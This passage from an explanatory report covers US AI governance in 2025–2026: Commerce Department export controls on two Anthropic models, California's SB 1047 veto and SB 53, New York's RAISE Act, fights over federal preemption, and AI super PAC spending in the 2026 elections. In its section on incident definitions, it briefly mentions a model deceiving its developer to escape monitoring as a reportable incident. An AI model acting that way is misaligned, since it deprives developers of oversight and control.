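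4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

A further clause states that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

### Export controls on two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

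The government imposed export controls over a security flaw that it thought foreign adversaries could exploit. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to those concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Pentagon had been fighting the company in court for months over a contract, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about security.

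The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for permission to launch the model widely.

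The Center for American Progress, a donor-funded think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this was licensing, because no company could treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a donor-funded group on the right, reaches the same conclusion. Some support came later, in October, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

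Congress did not vote on any of these actions. In 2018 it had given the Commerce Department broad power over exports of sensitive technology, when nobody was selling access to models like these. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the new use of that power unprecedented. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order fitted the administration's usual reliance on broad executive discretion. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly, and that doing so may have been legitimate in this case. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power that requires public reasons and court review.

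The outcome is in some ways closer to public opinion than the policy Trump campaigned on. Most Americans tell pollsters they want the government to keep AI under control, and for a few weeks it tightly controlled two of the most advanced models. But it did so because of a new capability and alarmed security officials, and there is no sign that polls had much to do with it. In the terms used earlier, congruence may have improved without any responsiveness.

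Voters cannot easily check even that, because the White House has not published the voluntary framework it finished in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). More than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and Democrats in Congress pressed for it in October. In November the administration refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a donation-funded group that had sued for them and thought it had an agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to read it, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

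*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while most developers of openly available models have not. Critics in 2023 feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would produce rules that favoured the biggest companies. That description fits the secret framework better than it fits Biden's order, which anyone could read.

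The sudden decision to vet models surprised technology companies, and some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In June, OpenAI offered Washington a complete plan for federal regulation, including a stronger testing centre (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

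So far these decisions have changed when models reach the public and who gets them first. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks. The order does not limit how powerful a model a company may train, and a company that uses its best model only internally has nothing to submit for a release decision.

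## State laws on frontier AI and the fight over federal preemption

A statute is harder to pass than an executive order and harder to undo. Congress has not passed one on frontier AI safety, so the first American laws on the subject came from California and New York. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a weaker one in 2025, which he signed. New York's governor then rewrote her state's bill to resemble California's. Meanwhile, technology companies and President Trump tried to override state AI laws.

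### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set out a developer's duties at each stage:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan.
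2. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.
3. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
4. Every year from 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

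If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first fine could reach $100 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made cloud companies identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

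In California an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose donors included Open Philanthropy. Encode, then called Encode Justice, is a youth-led group funded by foundations and individual donors. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and belongs to a network co-founded by Chris Hughes, a Facebook founder, and funded by wealthy donors and foundations.

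OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Critics also thought the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and threatened openly available models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This objection was much weaker against the final version, which applied the requirement only to copies that the developer still controlled. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

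The bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in late August 2024.

### Polls with opposite results

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59% and 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which businesses fund through their dues, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The institute and the chamber described the bill very differently in their questions. The institute asked about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The chamber asked about a new agency that would determine how companies could develop AI, with fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed state bureaucrats. The chamber also said that companies might leave California and take jobs with them.

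The chamber's question was more misleading, since few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. But the institute's question left out the costs. Most Californians probably liked the idea of compulsory safety tests, but hardly any can have had an opinion on the bill's clauses. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), published by one of the bill's sponsors, was right about public support for the idea but had much weaker evidence of support for the bill itself.

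### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't being used for anything risky. He wanted rules based on more evidence.

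Newsom's first objection is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserves its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it concentrates on the largest developers even more than SB 1047 did. The main change was in what those developers had to do. Newsom did not criticize the audits or the shutdown requirement in his message, but he did mention that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and earlier that month he had worried publicly about a chilling effect on the industry. The companies' opposition probably mattered more than he acknowledged in the message.

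The president of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, clause by clause

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, to include the report's findings. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project,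 a donor-funded group. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, were working on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. All the versions below required developers to write and publish a safety plan, but they differed on almost everything else.

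| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
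| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The definition of an incident also changed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, and an early RAISE draft published by the New York State Senate had a similar rule. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's most powerful model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that clause. A model's deception can count without an injury if the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes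 a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 also overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. This prevents city councils in the state from regulating frontier AI the way Cambridge's council regulated recombinant DNA in 1977, when Congress would not.

### What Governor Hochul cut

New York's RAISE Act lost provisions in two stages. Its sponsors dropped the audits and whistleblower protections before the legislature voted. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the whistleblower clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

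The second stage came in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the whole text of RAISE with SB 53's wording, almost verbatim, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it. The changes removed the ban on unsafe releases and the coverage of "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. They also made revenue, instead of spending on computing, the main test for the heaviest duties, so a company with billions in investment but little revenue would escape them. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

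Legislators won back some provisions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe their precautions "in detail". The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within the state's financial regulator and requires the companies to cover its running costs.

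Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. The New York Law Journal (2025) described it as going no further in substance than California's. That is nearly right about the companies' immediate duties, since most of the text is identical. But MultiState notes that the new office can require further disclosures by regulation, without another legislative vote. This may become the more important difference, because a regulator that companies already fund can tighten the rules gradually. The law takes effect in 2027.

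### Ninety-nine votes to one

Federal law can override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said later that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

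Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill that passes by simple majority may contain only budgetary measures. The opposition was unusually broad:

- Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May. They enforce many of the laws that the clause would have suspended.
- About 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, sent a letter in June.
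- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their states' authority.
- Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, which is funded largely by foundations and donors, feared for laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.
- AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, both funded by donors, wanted to protect bills like SB 53.
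- Conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon distrusted large technology companies.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played the decisive role. Her state had a new law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists, provided they did not burden AI systems too heavily. Opponents told her this condition would make the exemptions worthless. She abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the ban from the bill. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

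Senators were more divided over preemption than the 99–1 vote to remove the clause suggests. Republicans had 53 senators, so four of them could remove the clause if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them. Once it was clear that the clause would be removed, nobody had a reason to vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove his own clause. Many of the 99 still wanted preemption in some form.

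The AI safety groups could not have defeated the proposed federal ban on state AI laws alone. Most of the senators' arguments concerned children, musicians and states' rights, and the attorneys general and governors had a standing in Republican offices that advocacy groups lacked. The ban's defeat still helped frontier AI laws, because no federal ban blocked SB 53 when Newsom signed it three months later.

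### Later attempts to override the states

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 by proposing to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Attorneys general from both parties objected, as did some Republicans, and the leaders dropped the proposal in early December.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state rules on child safety. That exemption would remove a strong reason for many members of July's coalition to oppose preemption. The order could not cancel any state's law, since that takes an Act of Congress, a court ruling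 or a valid federal regulation. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order.

The most developed attempt at preemption in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The audits would go further than anything in California's or New York's law. Like the law that overrode Vermont's food labels, the draft would give industry a single, compulsory national rule.

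House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

By December 2026 Congress had not preempted state AI laws, and California's SB 53 had been in force for 11 months. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had contested every federal move towards preemption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which the executive order had criticised by name. That law concerns discrimination by automated systems, so the case may reveal little about how a court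 would treat SB 53. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

### A group chat for legislators

State legislators have little staff and often know nobody else in their building who works on AI, while lobbyists for a national company can visit every capital. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (March 2026) reports that Bores responded in 2025 by setting up "Frontier AI Legislators", a private group on the messaging service Signal. It had nine members from seven states, including Wiener.

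The chat's members exchange draft text and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said he had noticed lobbyists "sometimes saying different things to different people". Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, said the group made her less afraid to propose bills that would attract heavy lobbying. The chat costs almost nothing and slightly reduces the advantage in expertise that business has in what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

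Bores said he and Gounardes dropped the audit section from RAISE partly because other members of the group feared that a weak version would become the most any state could get. They preferred to save it for another bill. Hochul's use of SB 53 suggests the fear was reasonable. Borrowing text helps legislators coordinate, but it also gave her a ready-made weaker law to present as the national standard.

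All nine members were Democrats, which limits how far the method can spread.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how state politicians treated AI before the parties had settled positions on it. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also examined the debates over four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

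Democrats and Republicans agreed more on the need to address AI's risks than on how to do it. Of all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry.

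Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight.

The first is how politicians define the problem. Idaho's 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After arguments about race, the bill's Republican sponsor changed it to require only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously.

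Republican support also varied with the type of rule. Illinois legislators of both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans voted against a requirement to report applicants' race.

The remaining two factors are who takes part and which existing policy area the bill falls into. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations testified against a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes to it, while twelve civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for the limits.

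Only about 2% of those contacted responded to the survey, and none of the respondents were from California. The survey also predates ChatGPT and every bill in the table above. The research covered only laws that passed, so it left out any bills that a partisan fight had killed. The four cases are more persuasive than the percentages, but they are a small sample.

Their argument fits the later bills fairly well. SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote by 32 to 1 in May 2024, but in August, after intense lobbying, nine senators voted against it. SB 53 required disclosure, a kind of light rule that both parties had accepted before, yet its final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. In New York, the Senate approved the final changes to RAISE by 58 to 1 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), so many Republicans must have supported them. Frontier AI had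 therefore become a more partisan issue in California, but not everywhere. The sharpest division over preemption in 2025 was among Republicans.

### What the outside groups caused

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and two of the same sponsors, and reached the same governor's desk a year apart. Public opinion can't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, since there is no sign that it changed much in that year.

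The sponsors' clearest achievement was to put catastrophic risk before the legislature. California would have regulated AI without them. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, on what he called known risks. But few voters were asking for a bill about disasters that had not happened, so it depended on the sponsors to propose one. Their failed bill still contributed to later law, because the veto led Newsom to convene the experts whose report became the basis for SB 53.

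The sponsors had much less control over the content. An official analysis for the California State Assembly states that Wiener's bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and lists the provisions removed, including a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom's experts had recommended outside audits, so a lack of expert support cannot explain that cut. The governors had the final say, and both chose a version that the largest companies could accept.

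Anthropic's endorsement also helped SB 53, because it made it harder to claim that the law would drive AI companies out of California. A proposed federal ban on state AI laws had failed, and Congress had passed no law of its own, which gave Newsom a reason to act. Opposing Trump was also popular with Californian Democrats. The sponsors may have needed this timing as much as the weaker text.

### New conduct, or old promises in law?

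According to findings in both laws, developers were already doing much of what the laws require. SB 53's finding, which New York copied almost word for word, states that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice" (GovBuddy's *SB 53*). Wiener had described even SB 1047 as putting companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for the frameworks. The final text still requires a company to describe how it approaches each risk but doesn't specify how safe the model must be.

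A company can therefore comply by writing an undemanding plan. It can also weaken an existing plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Neither law would stop it from building or releasing any particular model.

Some duties are new, however. A company now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published plan, whereas it could previously abandon a voluntary promise without telling anyone. Large developers must also send California a confidential summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The federal order of June 2026 has no equivalent requirement. The laws probably matter most for developers that had published little, because all large developers must now do at least what the leading companies were already doing.

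An early dispute showed the value and limits of making companies' promises binding. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a donor-funded watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because of SB 53, the accusation was an allegation of lawbreaking as well as a threat to OpenAI's reputation. However, the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

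Outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies are behaving more safely. The reports on incidents and internal risks are exempt from public-records requests in both states, and New York's office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2028.

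## The 2026 American elections: AI money and data centre votes

In August 2025, AI investors and executives set up a super PAC network to defeat politicians like Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes. Bores entered the race for a seat in Congress that October. Other donors supported him, and his primary in June 2026 attracted more AI money than any other congressional race. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

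### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the network that opposed Bores, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Reporters often link the network to OpenAI because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the company.

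Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Much of its backing comes from Anthropic, which announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the group from using its money on elections. This condition probably makes little difference, because Anthropic's gift can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

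Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, with names such as Think Big and Defending Our Values. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that these arms ran advertisements that did not mention AI. A voter persuaded by such an advertisement would not have been voting on AI.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, mainly in races where the result was in doubt. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan puts the final figure at about $10 million, most of it spent on safe seats.

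The total for safe seats would be much larger if it included primaries in districts that one party dominates, such as Bores's, where Democrats outnumber Republicans seven to one. The winner of the Democratic primary there was almost certain to go to Congress, which gave donors a good reason to spend early.

### New York's 12th District

The district covers the middle of Manhattan, and its long-serving congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Leading the Future claimed in an early advertisement that laws like RAISE would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The network said it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, paid for a separate super PAC to support Bores. Larsen told Fortune (2026) that he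 was responding to threats to make an example of candidates who wanted regulation.

Press reports differ on how much these groups spent. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives the lowest figure for Bores's supporters, and AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which uses federal filings, gives the highest.

| Source | Spending covered | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
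|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit | Public First Action | About $11 million | Not given | Not given |
| Sledge | The two networks | Not given | Not given | $21.3 million |
| Stan | The two networks | About $15 million | $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| AInauten | AI super PACs on both sides | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | $27.41 million |
| WYSU | All AI and technology groups | Not given | Not given | More than $29 million |

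The sources that give a final figure for spending against Bores nearly agree, so their totals differ mostly in the money spent for him. Public First's $15 million and the $3.3 million from Larsen's super PAC add up to $18.3 million, and smaller groups or rounding could explain the remaining $1 million in AInauten's figure. WYSU's total is higher still because it includes other technology groups. Sledge's total is harder to explain because it would leave only about $13 million for Public First. He and Stan probably treated some payments differently. Bores's side spent more by every count, and more than twice as much by the most complete one.

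Bores still lost on 23 June, with 35% of the vote to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, came a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First had called him "very good on AI issues too". In his victory speech, Lasher told Anthropic and OpenAI that he wouldn't take his cues from either (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

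Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop one supporter of AI regulation, but the district nominated another. Public First's side spent $19 million, and its candidate lost. Because the two leading candidates largely agreed about AI, the result shows very little about what the district's voters thought of it. They had many other reasons to choose Lasher. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, reports that Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and that Bloomberg contributed $10 million in his support. According to Ballotpedia News, Lasher campaigned on his part in laws on gun control, abortion and the minimum wage.

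The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of California's AI bills, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In a March poll for Public First Action, Bores had 20% and led Lasher by one point, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attack advertisements, and Public First Action's side had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Both accounts come from groups that wanted him to win. Based on them, the early attacks probably didn't ruin him, but we can't tell how much he gained from a backlash and how much from friendly advertising and the heavy news coverage of the fight. As with Carrick Flynn in Oregon, the spending may have lifted a little-known candidate to second place without winning him the seat.

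Donors had mixed results in other primaries. In Illinois in March, the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Elsewhere, several candidates backed by AI groups won their nominations, including Republicans in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina.

### A Democratic landslide

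According to Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026), the Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats on 3 November, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their most since 1993. They also won control of most state legislative chambers for the first time since losing that majority in 2010.

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, some of it in Graham's primary runoff. White also lists the results of several other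 races in which one of the networks spent money.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
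| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); Larsen's super PAC: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

Democrats won all four races, regardless of which network had spent money or which party it had helped. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but most of the Republicans its own side had backed in the closest races also lost. The national swing explains these results well enough without AI. A network that had backed Democrats in the same districts would now look powerful, even if its advertisements had changed nobody's mind.

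A high win rate would be just as misleading, because any group can win more than 90% of its races by backing likely winners, without affecting a single result. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, reported winning 86 of the 93 races it spent in. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls its approach "back the winners". Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats.

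### Can advertising change votes?

Experiments measure persuasion better than win records do, because a campaign can contact a random group of voters and compare them with the rest. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman gathered the results of 49 such field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. By November most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit seldom outweighs that preference.

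Most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and post, while super PACs spend heavily on television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising changed votes in American elections from 2000 to 2018, with larger effects in races for Congress and state offices than for president. But the effect depends on one side having a clear advantage in advertising, and it is usually much smaller than the swing to the Democrats in 2026. The money may still have had an effect in South Carolina, where Graham might have lost by more without it.

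Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns can persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. This fits the fall in support for California's Proposition 37 during an expensive campaign against it. The finding also suggests that the AI networks were sensible to concentrate on primaries, even though neither side got what it wanted in the most expensive one. In New York, the two sides' messages may have partly cancelled each other out, and Lasher had wealthy supporters of his own.

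Money can also buy politicians' attention without affecting an election. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Some offices were told that the people attending were donors, and others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told the attendees were donors. Super PACs cannot give money to candidates, so the experiment is only a rough guide to their influence. Still, it offers a reason to spend on a safe seat, because its occupant will be voting on AI bills next year and may remember who helped.

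### Money as a warning

Super PAC spending could change policy without changing any votes, because a legislator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to introduce an AI bill. White told WYSU that sending a message to other candidates was one of the super PACs' main aims. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, gave a similar explanation to Rogelberg. Bores warned in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that every other politician would learn from the result whether AI could be kept in check at all.

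There were few signs of such fear in 2026. Lasher campaigned on AI safety while the attacks on Bores were at their height. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, ignored White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his June race for a state Senate seat. Larsen and others responded to the threat against Bores by spending more than those behind it had.

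But studying politicians who speak out can't show how many others the money has frightened, since those politicians will stay quiet. A proper test would compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the networks appeared, in states where the networks were more and less active. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because public hostility to AI was rising at the same time and gave legislators a reason to introduce more bills.

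The threat works only while politicians believe the money can defeat them. White argues that Fairshake has lost much of its influence over Congress because the industry spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and he won his Senate race anyway. The same probably applies to AI money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which would go much further in state legislative races, where campaigns are cheaper and candidates are less well known.

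### Forty of 41 measures

Voters voted directly on data centres, a physical part of the AI industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 data centre measures on ballots on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. The result went against data centres in 40 of the 41.

| Result | Kind of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Complete ban on data centres | 5 |
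| Approved | Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved | New zoning rules | 2 |
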